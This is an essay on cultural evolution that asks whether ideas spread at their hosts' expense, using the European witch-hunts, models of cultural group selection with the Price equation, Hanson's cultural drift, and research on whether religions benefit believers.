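Ruth Millikan posed a more exact problem, which is how an idea could acquire a purpose that conflicts with those of its hosts. In her theory, a thing's function is whatever selection favoured it for doing. Natural selection favoured our capacity to learn because it helped our genes, and we use it for purposes of our own. This capacity will sometimes go wrong, as when someone can't get a jingle out of her head. But in a passage that Dennett quotes, Millikan says there is no reason to suppose that such mishaps systematically produce memes whose purposes belong neither to the genes nor to the person.

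To meet the challenge, we have to show that an idea has some feature because that feature made earlier hosts spread it. Showing that the idea spreads or does harm isn't enough. Dennett points to the lancet fluke, a parasite that drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow both. Selection among flukes produced this behavior, so it isn't just a malfunction of the ant. He argues that a meme, like a fluke, can evolve to change its host's behavior for its own benefit without having a mind. This establishes that cultural parasites are possible, but we can't learn from an example in zoology whether any exist.

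The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the historian Steije Hofhuis think that some ideas do spread for their own benefit, but not many. In *Parasites of the Mind* (2018), they reserve the term "parasite" for certain systems of misbelief, or sets of false beliefs, that cultural evolution has shaped to spread and that subvert their hosts' interests. They reject what they call "panmemetics", the view that human culture is nothing but a swarm of selfish agents. They also refuse to call an idea a parasite merely because it lowers biological fitness, a definition that would include the habit of having small families, which many women were glad to adopt. In their 2017 draft, *Parasites of the mind*, they suggested that treating systems of misbelief as selfish agents was the only way to understand them properly. In the 2018 abstract, they say only that it can be fruitful, which is easier to defend.

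If they are right, the meme's-eye view is useful for only a small part of culture. Stewart-Williams guesses that about 95 percent of the science of cultural evolution could do without it. Much harmful culture would fall outside it too. Footbinding, for example, would count as a parasite only if some of its features became common because they recruited more families, and its thousand-year history doesn't show that this happened.

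### How a witch-hunt grew

Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. Villagers had feared harmful magic long before, but a new cluster of beliefs, which historians call the cumulative concept of witchcraft, first appeared in the western Alps in the fifteenth century. Hofhuis and Boudry argue that its main parts were well suited to producing more suspects.

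Suppose hail destroys a village's crop and the neighbours blame a widow with a reputation for sorcery. Under the old beliefs, they have one suspect and one crime. Under the new beliefs, a witch had made a pact with the Devil, who was thought to appear to her as a handsome, well-dressed man, seduce her, and give her magical powers in return for her service. The widow therefore belongs to an organised enemy, and any other woman in the village might have joined it. Witches were also thought to meet at night at sabbats, where they worshipped the Devil and received his instructions, so the widow must have seen other witches and can name them. And because witches supposedly flew to sabbats on goats or pitchforks, the others may live several valleys away.

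Torture produced apparent evidence for these beliefs. Because witches supposedly acted in secret, jurists treated witchcraft as an exceptional crime, for which they could set aside the normal limits on torture. The widow confesses and names her neighbours, who confess in turn, and each confession seems to confirm the rest.

A hunt grew faster when each suspect named more people. Interrogators had usually been satisfied with up to twenty names, but around Trier, in western Germany, they extracted far more, and one suspect named sixty people. Suppose a court tries 3% of the people named. If each suspect gives twenty names, each trial leads to 0.6 further trials on average, and the hunt dies out after two or three trials. If each gives sixty, each trial leads to 1.8 more, and the fifth round has about nineteen new trials.

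### Who gained?

The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought this system "too well designed" to be an accident, and many scholars have looked for the people it was designed to serve. According to Hofhuis and Boudry, experts have now largely given up on the main candidates.

| Supposed beneficiary | Supposed gain | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The churches | a weapon against religious opponents | Catholics often tried other Catholics |
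| The rich | poor people's anger turned on witches instead | members of the elite often accused one another |
| Men | women kept in their place | about a quarter of the victims were men, and women were often among the accusers |
| Judges and officials | the property of the dead | it rarely reached them, and trials were slow and expensive |
| The community | relief from its tensions | large panics made the tensions worse |

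The surviving documents don't support a hidden plan either. In them, witch hunters warned one another about witches and did not discuss how to subdue the poor. The hunts were also erratic, flaring up in one town and then disappearing for years. If the hunters had been keeping such a motive quiet, the hunts should have fallen on the same sort of victim in place after place.

This is good evidence that the hunts had no single beneficiary, but it doesn't show that nobody gained. Johann Linden, a clergyman who lived through the hunts at Trier, wrote that notaries and innkeepers grew rich and that the executioner rode about like a nobleman, dressed in gold and silver. Once a hunt had begun, these people had a reason to keep it going. Irons's suspicion that accusers use the charge of witchcraft against their rivals also fits some of the trials. Hofhuis and Boudry accept that greed and family quarrels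 mattered in particular cases, and deny only that they explain the scale of the hunts.

A more recent theory gives the churches a better motive. The economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ (2018) gathered records of about 43,000 people tried for witchcraft and found that trials were most intense where Catholics and Protestants were competing for followers. They suggest that churches used trials to advertise their power to protect people from the Devil. A church could do this by trying its own parishioners, so the fact that Catholics tried Catholics doesn't count against the theory. The same pattern might also arise if religious conflict made people more afraid. But the statistical result carries more weight than the lack of documentary evidence, and it makes the case against human beneficiaries less secure than Hofhuis and Boudry suggest.

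### Trier

After years of terrible weather, rumours of witchcraft spread through the countryside around Trier, and in the 1580s suspects there began to name people in the city. Young boys confessed to attending large sabbats and identified people they had seen there. They and others named wealthy citizens as well as poor women. One was Dietrich Flade, the president of the university and the richest man in town, who had presided over witch trials. The authorities burned him in 1589. In the nearby territory of the abbey of St. Maximin, hunters killed about 500 people, a fifth of the population, according to ProSocial World's *Witch-Hunting* (2023), in which Hofhuis summarises his research.

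Trier gained nothing from the hunts. Its people lived in terror, Protestants gleefully held it up as a city of sinners, and a few decades later residents wrote about the hunts with anguish. Trier held some smaller trials afterwards and never held another hunt on that scale. But news sheets, chronicles and sermons carried the story across Germany, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a well-known handbook on prosecuting witches. Readers concluded that witches were far more numerous than they had thought, that sabbats were huge, and that courts should listen to children. Large hunts followed in Ellwangen, Bamberg, Eichstätt and Würzburg.

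Hofhuis and Boudry's theory depends on this second kind of spread, from town to town. Ideas about witches varied a great deal. In the province of Holland, people who believed in the sabbat tended to picture a modest dance nearby with a few witches. A hunt there rarely killed more than a handful of people, and hardly anyone elsewhere heard of it. Where people believed in great gatherings, a hunt could kill dozens or hundreds, and news of it spread widely. In 1562 the courts at Wiesensteig executed 62 people after reports of a large sabbat, and this encouraged big hunts in other places. The beliefs that happened to cause the largest hunts therefore got the most publicity, and people elsewhere adopted them and added their own variations without needing to understand why the beliefs spread.

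Heinrich Kramer, a friar, wrote the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to persuade others to hunt witches, but he apparently did not see how useful the idea of the witches' sabbat would be. He mentions it only in passing, although it already existed and would have served his purpose better than anything else in the book. A long lull in witch-hunting followed. One author's oversight doesn't prove much about others, but it suggests that even a keen promoter could not see which belief would do the most damage.

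### Selection or fear?

A reader of Stewart-Williams asked what observation could show that a custom serves people rather than memes. For the witch-hunts, at least, it would count against the meme theory if the beliefs behind large hunts had spread to other towns no more often than the beliefs behind small ones. Hofhuis and Boudry's examples suggest that they did spread more often, but the examples are few, and we know about most of these hunts because they were large. A fair test would start from a list of many towns, with what people there believed, how many they killed and who later imitated them. It would have to include towns where lurid beliefs led to neither killings nor imitation.

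The theory would also fail if people had shaped the beliefs deliberately, and for one part of the system they more or less did. Interrogators asked suspects whom they had seen at the sabbat because they wanted names, as inquisitors had long wanted names from heretics. This would have been a sensible way to uncover a real conspiracy. Determined people with a false belief are therefore enough to explain the questioning, and probably the torture too, without blind selection, which supports Midgley's point about motives. The theory better explains the beliefs in night flight and enormous sabbats, because nobody seems to have come to believe in these in order to catch more people.

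The Basque witch hunt shows how much depended on the courts. From 1609, people in the Basque country accused one another of attending sabbats, flying at night and bewitching children, and well over a thousand children confessed to being witches. The same beliefs had devastated Trier. But Alonso de Salazar Frías, an inquisitor, checked the confessions, found no evidence that any of it had happened, and persuaded the Spanish Inquisition to demand much better proof. After that, it practically stopped burning witches. Hofhuis and Boudry can accommodate this, because they count low standards of proof among the ideas that spread from Trier. But stories about witches were still not enough to sustain a persecution without a court willing to believe them.

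The philosopher of biology Margaret Farrell is unconvinced for another reason. In Nautilus' *Why Did Witch Hunts Go Viral?* (2019), she argues that calling witch beliefs selfish only repeats that they were self-reinforcing, since trials led to more trials. She suggests that many people may have merely gone along with others. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants matching the lengths of lines gave the same plainly wrong answer as the rest of the group about a third of the time. Conformity may well have kept doubters quiet once a hunt began. But it can't explain how a belief gets started in a town where few people hold it, and Farrell concedes that it leaves open why these beliefs in particular took hold. "Self-reinforcing" also describes only what happened in Trier once the trials had begun. Hofhuis and Boudry's theory is more than a repetition of this because they also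 make a claim, which could be false, about why beliefs that worked this way became more common across Germany over seventy years.

Historians have often compared witch-hunts to disease, though mostly as a figure of speech. Robin Briggs called the large hunts "parasitic", and Wolfgang Behringer wrote that they spread contagiously without any coordinated political effort. Like many other experts, both distrust general theories of the hunts and prefer to explain them place by place. Hofhuis has since made the full argument in a book, *The Evolutionary History of Witch-hunting* (2024).

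The historian Brian Levack comes closest to describing the mechanism. He suggests that an inquisitor would take his questions from a manual and add a twist from the case before him or from his own imagination, and that the next manual would include the twist. This would give the theory the copying and variation it needs. It also implies that trials should tend to follow the arrival of new manuals, which researchers can check by comparing the dates.

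## Does culture serve groups at the expense of their members?

The witch-hunts killed people and also ruined the towns that held them. Other customs harm many of the people who follow them but benefit their group. In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin suggested that a tribe with many brave, obedient and patriotic members would defeat most others, even though the brave often die young. Researchers now apply this idea mainly to customs. In cultural group selection, cultural variants spread because the groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups imitate them.

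The most obvious way for a group's culture to spread is conquest. The victors can absorb the people they defeat instead of killing them all. The Comanche took many captives, whose descendants were Comanche within a generation or two. A group can also grow faster than others, as early farmers did when they spread across Europe at the expense of foragers. The third way is imitation. In the nineteenth century, German dye companies persuaded their governments to pay for university chemists, hired the chemists' students and set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 they dominated the world market, and British and American firms later copied the laboratories. Some researchers add migration, because people leave badly run places for better ones and take up the customs they find there.

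All of this requires groups to stay different from one another. Copying the majority helps, because newcomers pick up the local custom. Punishment helps even more. If punishing does little harm to the punisher and a lot to the punished, a group can keep almost any norm in place, whether or not the norm does any good. Competition between groups then determines which of these norms become common.

### A norm that loses ground in every group

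Suppose two villages of equal size each depend on an irrigation canal, and some villagers follow a norm of spending several days a year repairing it. In the first village 80 percent follow the norm, and in the second 20 percent do. Without a canal, everyone would leave one successor, meaning a child who grows up to follow the same custom. Repairing the canal reduces a person's number of successors by 0.1, while the water increases every villager's number by 0.5 times the share of villagers who follow the norm.

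In the first village, everyone gains 0.4 from the water, so carriers leave 1.3 successors and shirkers 1.4. In the second, everyone gains 0.1, so carriers leave 1.0 and shirkers 1.1. Because carriers leave fewer successors than shirkers in both villages, their share falls from 80 to 78.8 percent in the first and from 20 to 18.5 percent in the second. But the first village grows by 32 percent and the second by only 8 percent, so the share of carriers across both villages rises from 50 to 51.7 percent.

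The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, separates these two effects:

W × ΔP = Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp)

Here p is the share of carriers in a village, w is the average number of successors its members leave, and capital letters stand for the same quantities in the whole population. Δ means the change over one generation. The covariance, Cov(w, p), measures the tendency of villages with more carriers to grow faster, and is 0.036 here. The last term, −0.016, is the average change inside the villages, with faster-growing villages counting for more. Adding the two terms gives 0.02, and dividing by W, which is 1.2, gives a rise in P of 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

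If nothing else changes, the norm's share peaks at about 59 percent after eight generations and then falls towards zero, because by then most people live in the first village, where shirkers are still gaining. The norm lasts only if something stops its decline inside villages, such as a fine for missing canal duty. Henrich points out in a reply to critics that the effects within groups can then cancel out, so that only differences between groups change how common the norm is.

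### How different are neighbouring groups?

*Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* also describes an additive model, in which each carrier of a norm bears a cost c and the whole group shares a benefit b. The norm spreads if b × F is greater than c, where F is the fraction of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups rather than within them (geneticists write it F_ST). The two villages in the example are very different, with F at 0.36, so the benefit must be more than about 2.8 times the cost. It is five times the cost, so the norm spreads.

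Real neighbours differ much less, particularly in their genes, because people marry across the border. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, found that cultural differences between neighbouring populations, estimated from answers to the World Values Survey, were roughly ten times as large as genetic ones. A custom with an F of 0.08 can spread when its benefit is more than 12.5 times its cost, while a gene with an F of 0.008 needs a benefit more than 125 times its cost. Bownds (2009), in *Prosociality in large human groups more likely due to culture*, relays part of their explanation. When a group fails and its neighbours take in the survivors, the survivors' genes mix with everyone else's, but the groups' customs stay distinct. Discover's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* gives language as the clearest case, since it can perfectly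 separate two neighbouring peoples who look alike.

National surveys are a rough stand-in for the small societies in which people lived for most of their history. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) came closer, surveying 759 Kenyan herders about 49 cultural traits. F averaged 0.087 to 0.215 between peoples with different languages, but was only 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same people. For comparison, the relatedness of first cousins is 0.125. By the simple rule, a norm that leaves its followers worse off needs a benefit of about 5 to 12 times their loss to spread through competition between peoples. To spread through competition between clans, it needs a benefit of at least 17 times their loss, and in the worst case 500 times.

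The theory also requires groups to fail fairly often. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) looked for evidence in ethnographers' records from New Guinea, where war between clans was frequent. According to their figures, which Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, between 1.6 and 31.3 percent of clans died out in each 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 percent. Among the Mae Enga, the figure was 18 percent. A clan usually ended when it lost a war and its members scattered to relatives in other clans. Soltis and his colleagues calculated that at such rates, a norm that helped its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of the competing groups.

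This is fast enough to matter over the ten thousand years since farming began, but far too slow to explain changes within a lifetime. The real pace may be even slower. Turchin notes that whole peoples rarely disappeared in New Guinea, which still has more than a thousand languages, and that most of the fighting was between clans of the same people. If New Guinean clans were as alike as Kenyan ones, the groups that died out most often had the fewest differences between them for selection to act on.

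### Natural selection or ordinary history?

In 2016 Richerson and colleagues reviewed the evidence for cultural group selection. They argued that children readily learn their own group's norms, that these norms differ between neighbouring groups, and that the differences often help decide which groups win wars and which businesses survive. They admitted they could not say how much of human cooperation this process explains compared with rival processes. In one of the critical replies published with the review, Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham argued that self-interested people can create rules that benefit their group without any competition between groups, by bargaining over the rules and holding each other to them. If most rules arise this way, they should match members' interests more closely than rules that spread through war, at least for members with enough power to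 bargain.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had already rejected the whole approach in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). He argues that natural selection explains something only where things make many copies of themselves, with blind errors, over many generations. The Roman Empire grew larger instead of producing many small empires, each slightly different from the original. Its generals and lawmakers also planned what they did, as did the German dye makers, so the changes they made were not blind errors. Historians have long known that states with good armies and sound taxes tend to expand, and Pinker thinks calling this selection adds nothing.

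Henrich repeats his and Boyd's reply to Sperber that models of cultural evolution don't need exact copying. They don't need blind errors either, since some of the earliest models let people improve a custom by thinking about it. He seems right, and the models add something to history. A historian who reads that one clan defeated another would not think to ask what fraction of the variation in their customs lay between clans, yet the answer determines whether a costly norm could have spread this way. But Pinker's point about planning still matters when we ask whose interests an institution serves. If a ruler designed it, its success may be better evidence of what the ruler wanted than of what was good for his subjects.

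Pinker and Henrich also disagree about why people cooperate with strangers. Pinker thinks feelings that evolved for relatives and long-term exchange partners are enough to explain it, because people extend them to strangers whom they treat as if they might meet again. Henrich cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. He argues that if players were acting on instincts suited to village life, villagers should be at least as fair and as ready to punish as city people. But people from larger societies that relied more on markets made fairer offers and more often punished unfair ones. This is good evidence that people learn such norms from their society, though it doesn't show that the norms spread through competition between groups.

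### Who pays for a group's success?

Pinker's most useful argument here is about soldiers. If competition between groups had bred a love of self-sacrifice, men should volunteer for near-certain death, as bees seem to. But men in tribal wars mostly prefer ambushes with little risk to themselves. Early states relied on slaves and brutal punishment. In the First World War, many men volunteered because they expected a short war, and armies later posted soldiers behind the lines with orders to shoot anyone who would not advance. Pinker accepts that a group could expand by forcing or tricking a steady supply of its members into suicide attacks, but denies that this would make them altruists.

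This may be a problem for the idea that humans evolved to be self-sacrificing, but it makes the conflict of interests in culture worse. A norm of obedience can make an army win and the king rich, while the conscripts who follow it die. Most of them obey because refusing is even more dangerous, so their obedience isn't evidence that the norm is good for them.

The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, show that this can happen without a king. They raid neighbouring peoples for cattle in parties that average 315 men, most of whom are not close relatives. No chief can order them to go, but men of the same age and neighbourhood shame or beat those who desert or hang back. About half of all deaths among Turkana men come from fighting with other peoples, and about one in a hundred from violence among the Turkana themselves. Pinker cites these raids because the men need the threat of punishment, and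 Richerson cites them because a shared norm supplies that threat. The norm brings in cattle, and probably protects the herds at home. It also gets many young men killed, and the people they raid bear losses and get nothing in return.

A small change to the canal example shows why group selection does nothing to prevent this. Suppose that carriers of the norm go raiding instead. Each carrier still loses 0.1, but the raiders' village gains nothing. Each member of the other village loses 0.5 times the share of raiders.

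| | Repairing a canal | Raiding the other village |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers in the first village | 80% → 78.8% | 80% → 78.0% |
| Carriers in the second village | 20% → 18.5% | 20% → 17.2% |
| Carriers overall | 50% → 51.7% | 50% → 52.9% |
| Average number of successors (1 without the norm) | 1.20 | 0.70 |

Both terms on the right of the Price equation are the same as before, 0.036 and −0.016. The raiding norm spreads a little faster, because the same advantage counts for more in a shrinking population. The canal leaves nobody worse off than if the norm had never existed, while the raids leave everybody worse off, including the people in the winning village. Selection depends on how well a group does relative to its rivals, and a group can gain that advantage by making its rivals worse off.

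The biologist David Sloan Wilson, in *Human cultures are primarily adaptive at the group level*, makes a very strong claim for the theory, though he allows for chance, by-products, and customs that no longer fit their surroundings. If he is right, most long-lived cultures should be good at keeping a group together and getting it through competition. But the norms in both columns of the table do this, so to know whether a culture is good for people, we would also have to know how its group succeeded and how its members and neighbours fared.

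### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson has the opposite worry, that competition between cultures has become too weak. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and many related essays, he distinguishes two kinds of cultural change. Within a culture, thousands of firms and individuals can try out a new phone or a new way to run a warehouse, and bad versions soon fail. This kind of change works better than ever. But people can't easily depart on their own from norms their whole society shares, such as what it admires, how long young people should study, and when they should marry. For these norms, Hanson argues, the real test is whether the cultures that hold them survive.

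Such a test works well when there are many cultures, when the badly adapted ones fail, and when neither their norms nor their surroundings change too fast for selection to keep up. Hanson thinks these conditions roughly held a few centuries ago, when there were thousands of poor, fairly isolated peasant cultures, often struck by famine, disease and war. Since then, peasant cultures have merged into nations, and educated people in most nations now share much the same outlook. Wealth, medicine and peace keep alive cultures that would once have failed. Norms now change within decades, and so do the conditions they have to suit. Shared norms therefore drift, and nothing corrects them. His main evidence is falling birth rates, and he expects small, inward-looking groups with large families, such as the Amish, eventually to replace the dominant culture.

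The canal villages illustrate the first part of this. If they merge into one village with 50 percent carriers, everyone gets the same amount of water, but only the carriers give anything up for it. The covariance term in the Price equation becomes zero, and the share of carriers falls to 47.9 percent in a generation instead of rising to 51.7.

Selection between cultures may never have worked as well as Hanson's argument requires. It took centuries to spread a single useful norm, according to the New Guinea estimates. Conquest did not reliably spread the victors' customs either. The Mongols and later the Manchus conquered China, and neither people bound their daughters' feet, but footbinding outlasted both dynasties. If selection was this slow and erratic, we have lost less than Hanson thinks.

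Hanson may also exaggerate how alike cultures have become. In the World Values Survey, countries' answers to several questions moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, especially on tolerance and personal freedom. He can reply that cultures have still converged on what matters for survival. Birth rates support him on this point, since they have fallen almost everywhere.

Describing all recent change as drift is also misleading. People gave up footbinding because reformers persuaded them that it was cruel and unnecessary, which is not much like a random mutation. Hanson doubts that such reasons track what a culture needs to last, because people learn from the same culture which reasons to find convincing. That worry is fair for norms whose effects take a century to appear, but much weaker for norms like footbinding, whose effects a mother could see in her daughter's feet.

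Hanson openly judges cultures by their long-run survival. He points out to people who care more about other things that their values may die out if their culture does. But by the standard of health and experienced welfare, the selection whose loss he regrets was mostly a disaster for the people who went through it, because it worked through children starving and villages burning. A society that gradually shrinks over three centuries while its members live long, contented lives fails his test. Its members would have little reason to complain, although the last of them might struggle to find someone to care for them.

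## Do religions benefit believers, or spread at their expense?

The Amish, whom Hanson expects to outlast the dominant culture, forbid their members to own cars and usually end their children's schooling at fourteen. Most Amish children still join the church as adults. We can't tell from this whether the religion is good for them. It may last because it helps Amish communities, because it suits the way people think anyway, or because it makes leaving hard. Researchers have developed each of these explanations into a general account of religion.

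### Adaptation, by-product or parasite

David Sloan Wilson argues in *Darwin's Cathedral* (2002) that religions are mostly adaptations that help groups act together. One of his examples is Bali, where rice farmers on the same hillside share water and have to leave their fields fallow at the same time to starve out pests. Priests at water temples set the schedule. In the 1970s, officials told farmers to ignore it and plant new varieties as often as they could, and pests and water shortages spread. If most religions work like this, groups with more binding religions should outlast others, and their members should usually benefit.

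The psychologist Ara Norenzayan applies this idea to dealings with strangers. In a city, unlike a village, people can cheat without everyone soon finding out. *Religion and Morality* describes his suggestion that belief in watchful, punishing gods served as an "eye in the sky", which allowed groups of believers to grow and prosper. This "Big Gods" hypothesis also predicts that believers deal more fairly with people they will never meet.

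Pascal Boyer, Scott Atran and Justin Barrett think that religion is mainly a by-product of mental habits that evolved for other purposes. For example, people readily suspect that someone unseen is nearby, because mistaking the wind for a prowler is less dangerous than missing a real one. In 1996, Barrett and Frank Keil had students read stories in which God answers prayers. The students said that God can do any number of things at once, but they often remembered the stories as if he had finished answering one prayer before turning to the next. Their intuitions about ordinary persons had overridden the doctrine they professed. On this account, similar gods and ghosts should turn up everywhere, whether or not they benefit anyone.

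In "Viruses of the Mind", Dawkins pointed to teachings that seem made to protect a religion, such as the idea that faith without evidence is a virtue. Dennett was more cautious in *Breaking the Spell* (2006), and left open whether a particular religion helps believers, harms them or does neither. If some religions are parasites, teachings that win or keep believers should become common even where the believers would be better off without them.

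### Communes with strict rules

Communes are a good place to test the adaptation account, because they fail if members eat from the common store without doing their share of the work. Richard Sosis compared 200 American communes and found that the secular ones were up to four times as likely to dissolve in any given year as the religious ones. To find out why, Sosis and Bressler recorded what 83 nineteenth-century communes demanded of their members, such as giving up meat, alcohol or private property, in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). The religious communes made more than twice as many demands as the secular ones. Religious communes with more demands lasted longer, but strictness made no clear difference among secular communes.

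Irons proposed that religious practices work as signs of commitment that are hard to fake, and Sosis develops the idea in *Why aren’t we all hutterites?*. Suppose that life in a commune is worth 10 a year more than life outside, and that anyone who joins must hand over belongings worth 30. Someone who means to stay for ten years comes out 70 ahead. A freeloader who expects to be found out after a year would lose 20, so he stays away, and the members can trust one another. Committed members therefore gain on balance, despite what they give up.

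But a member who becomes unhappy in her second year has already lost the 30 and has nothing left to start again with elsewhere. A rule that keeps out freeloaders can therefore also stop unhappy members from leaving, and counting the years a group survived doesn't distinguish between the two effects.

The statistics are also hard to interpret, because communes that lasted longer had more time to add rules and probably left more records of them. The advantage of religion may depend on the period. Among 454 modern American communes, religion had no significant direct effect on survival between 1995 and 2000, after accounting for each commune's size, age and whether it owned its land.

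The celibate Shakers were among the most durable of the nineteenth-century groups. They may also have lived fairly well, since they had secure food and housing, and women shared in the leadership.

### Playing for coins under a watchful god

Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues tested the idea of watchful gods in *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (2016), using a game played by 591 people in eight communities. Each player had 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. One cup was for a distant stranger of the same religion. The other was for the player or, in another version, for someone in the same community. For each coin, the player silently chose a cup and rolled the die. The player was to put the coin in the chosen cup if the die showed one colour, and in the other cup if it showed the second.

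Since nobody else knew which cup the player had chosen, cheating was easy and no individual could be caught. But honest play should put about 15 coins in each cup. One player with 17 coins in his own cup may have been lucky, but if a hundred players average 17, some of them almost certainly didn't follow the die. Players who thought their god knew more and punished more gave more to the distant stranger.

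Martin Lang and colleagues extended the study in 2019 to 2,228 people in 15 societies, and added a game in which players divided the coins as they liked. They found a link between punishing, watchful gods and fairer allocations, which Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues describe as small but robust in *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023). Bendixen's team used the same games to test whether it matters that a god cares about morality. They asked people to list whatever angers a god, rather than rate the god on a fixed scale. People who listed more immoral acts did not reliably play more fairly.

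This casts some doubt on the claim that moralising gods in particular make people fair. Fear of a watchful god seems to work more like punishment, which can sustain almost any norm. It could equally make people deal honestly with strangers, pay a priest or shun a neighbour.

These games also don't show that belief caused the fairness. The researchers didn't assign the players' beliefs, and a scrupulous person may both follow the die and imagine a strict god. Experiments that remind people of religion avoid this problem, but secular reminders of moral rules may work just as well.

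### Did big gods come before big societies?

In 2019, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that moralising gods usually appeared only after societies had passed about a million people. If so, belief in them could not have caused that growth. The study used data on 414 societies over 10,000 years from Seshat, a database in which historians code the features of past societies century by century.

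In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) found that 490 of the 801 data points on moralising gods were unknown, and that the 2019 analysis had counted every one of them as an absence. Only one of the 12 regions used for the main test had a known absence before the first known presence. Hawaii's moralising gods first appeared in the data when Europeans arrived to write about them, although they were probably much older. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by a century, the result reversed, and the gods came before the growth in social complexity. Russell Gray, who had told Scientific American that the 2019 paper did "substantial damage" to the Big Gods hypothesis, co-wrote this critique.

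Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021. According to Retraction Watch, they agreed that the findings were less robust than they had first claimed. They later published a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, in which they maintain that the main findings hardly change.

In their most informative reanalysis, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (2021), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues coded seven elements of belief in supernatural punishment and reward, such as whether it was certain, whether it applied to rulers and whether common people believed in it. Strongly moralising religion arrived, on average, about 300 years after a society had passed roughly 200,000 people, and it didn't predict later growth. Cavalry, better weapons and more productive farming predicted both larger societies and more moralising religion, so war and food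 supply may have driven both.

The timing is less damaging to Norenzayan than it sounds. By the team's own figures, the first trace of any moralising belief came on average about a thousand years before morality became a religion's main concern, though the median was 450 years. So in many regions, people probably feared some supernatural punishment before their societies grew large. Scientific American's *Complex Societies Evolved without Belief in All-Powerful Deity* reports that Joseph Watts and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the islands between Madagascar and Easter Island, where a general belief in supernatural punishment tended to come before political complexity and supreme moralising gods came after it. But when Turchin and colleagues tested the earliest traces of belief, they found no sign that these made societies grow either.

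Their analysis still relies on experts' inferences about people who left no writing. They got much the same answer when they left out the unknown cases, but the remaining societies are mostly later and better documented. Purzycki and other critics used a simulation to argue that the method cannot identify causes. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Big Gods and big science*, replied that the simulation made unrealistic assumptions. The claim that societies needed big gods before they could grow large now looks weak. The more modest claim, that such gods helped hold large societies together, may well be true, but it is harder to test this way.

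If war did drive the spread of moralising religion, kings may have gained more from the religion than believers did, since belief in a god who punishes desertion is useful to a king who needs his soldiers to stay and fight.

### Are believers better off?

Studies of individual believers offer more direct evidence. For *Association of Religious Service Attendance With Mortality Among Women* (2016), Shanshan Li and colleagues followed 74,534 American nurses for up to 16 years. Those who attended services more than once a week were 33 percent less likely to die during the study than those who never attended, after the researchers adjusted for smoking, earlier illness, depression and many other factors.

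Without such adjustment, a figure like this would mean little. Suppose that half of a town's older people are healthy and half are frail, that 60 percent of the healthy and 30 percent of the frail go to church, and that churchgoing has no effect on their survival. If 10 percent of the healthy and 40 percent of the frail die over the next ten years, 20 percent of churchgoers will die, compared with 29 percent of the rest. Churchgoers would appear to have a 31 percent lower risk only because frail people are less likely to go. Li and colleagues guarded against this as well as they could, but researchers can adjust only for what they have measured.

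The evidence on happiness is broad but has a similar weakness. The Global Flourishing Study, whose first results came out in 2025, surveyed about 200,000 people in 22 countries and found that those who attended religious services generally reported doing better in life. But believers who are miserable in their church may leave and be counted among the non-religious, which raises the average for those who stay and lowers it for everyone else.

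Sociologists have found that much of what churchgoers gain from attending is friendship. Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam found in 2010 that Americans who went every week but had no close friends in the congregation were about as satisfied with life as people who never went. Ed Diener, Louis Tay and David Myers (2011) found that religious people were happier than others mainly in countries where life was hard, and that the difference largely disappeared in rich, secular countries. Both results suggest that a religion can benefit people through the help and friendship it organises, which other institutions can sometimes provide as well.

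Randomised experiments avoid self-selection, but few exist. In *Randomizing Religion* (2021), Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan studied thousands of very poor households in the Philippines, some of them randomly chosen to receive evangelical Protestant teaching. Six months after the programme ended, the chosen households were more religious and earned more than the others, but they were no more satisfied with life and saw themselves as poorer relative to other people. This is evidence against a large, quick benefit from belief, but the study didn't measure the effects of a lifetime in a congregation.

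Ramadan moves through the seasons, so Muslims far from the equator fast for many more hours a day in some years than in others. Filipe Campante and David Yanagizawa-Drott used this variation to isolate the effects of fasting in *Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness?* (2015). They report that longer fasts slowed economic growth in Muslim countries but made Muslims more satisfied with their lives. An economist who looked only at incomes would have concluded that the fast was harmful. Some of the satisfaction may come from doing what their religion taught them to value, but it still has value.

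### The people an average leaves out

A religion can be good for its average member and still harm some people badly. The Dogon of Mali traditionally sent women to a special hut during menstruation. Anyone could see who was there, so men could work out when a woman was likely to have conceived. In 2012, Beverly Strassmann and colleagues compared the DNA of 1,706 pairs of fathers and sons. The supposed father was not the biological father in 1.3 percent of pairs among followers of the indigenous religion and 2.9 percent among Christians. The taboo seems to have served husbands by exposing their wives to surveillance.

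A monk's celibacy may benefit his family at the expense of his own biological fitness. In a 2022 study of a Buddhist community in western China, Alberto Micheletti, Ruth Mace and colleagues found that men with a monk for a brother had more children, and that grandparents with a monk son had more grandchildren. In their model, natural selection could favour sending a son to a monastery only if the parents made the decision. The boy himself would have left more descendants by refusing. As with footbinding, other people made a decision that the child had to live with, though a monk may have been glad of his life.

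Dissenters often cannot avoid the harms of a religion. In 2019, according to the Pew Research Center, 79 countries and territories had laws against blasphemy and 22 had laws against leaving a religion. Even without such laws, a family may cut off a daughter who stops believing, and she could lose the friendships that make churchgoers happier.

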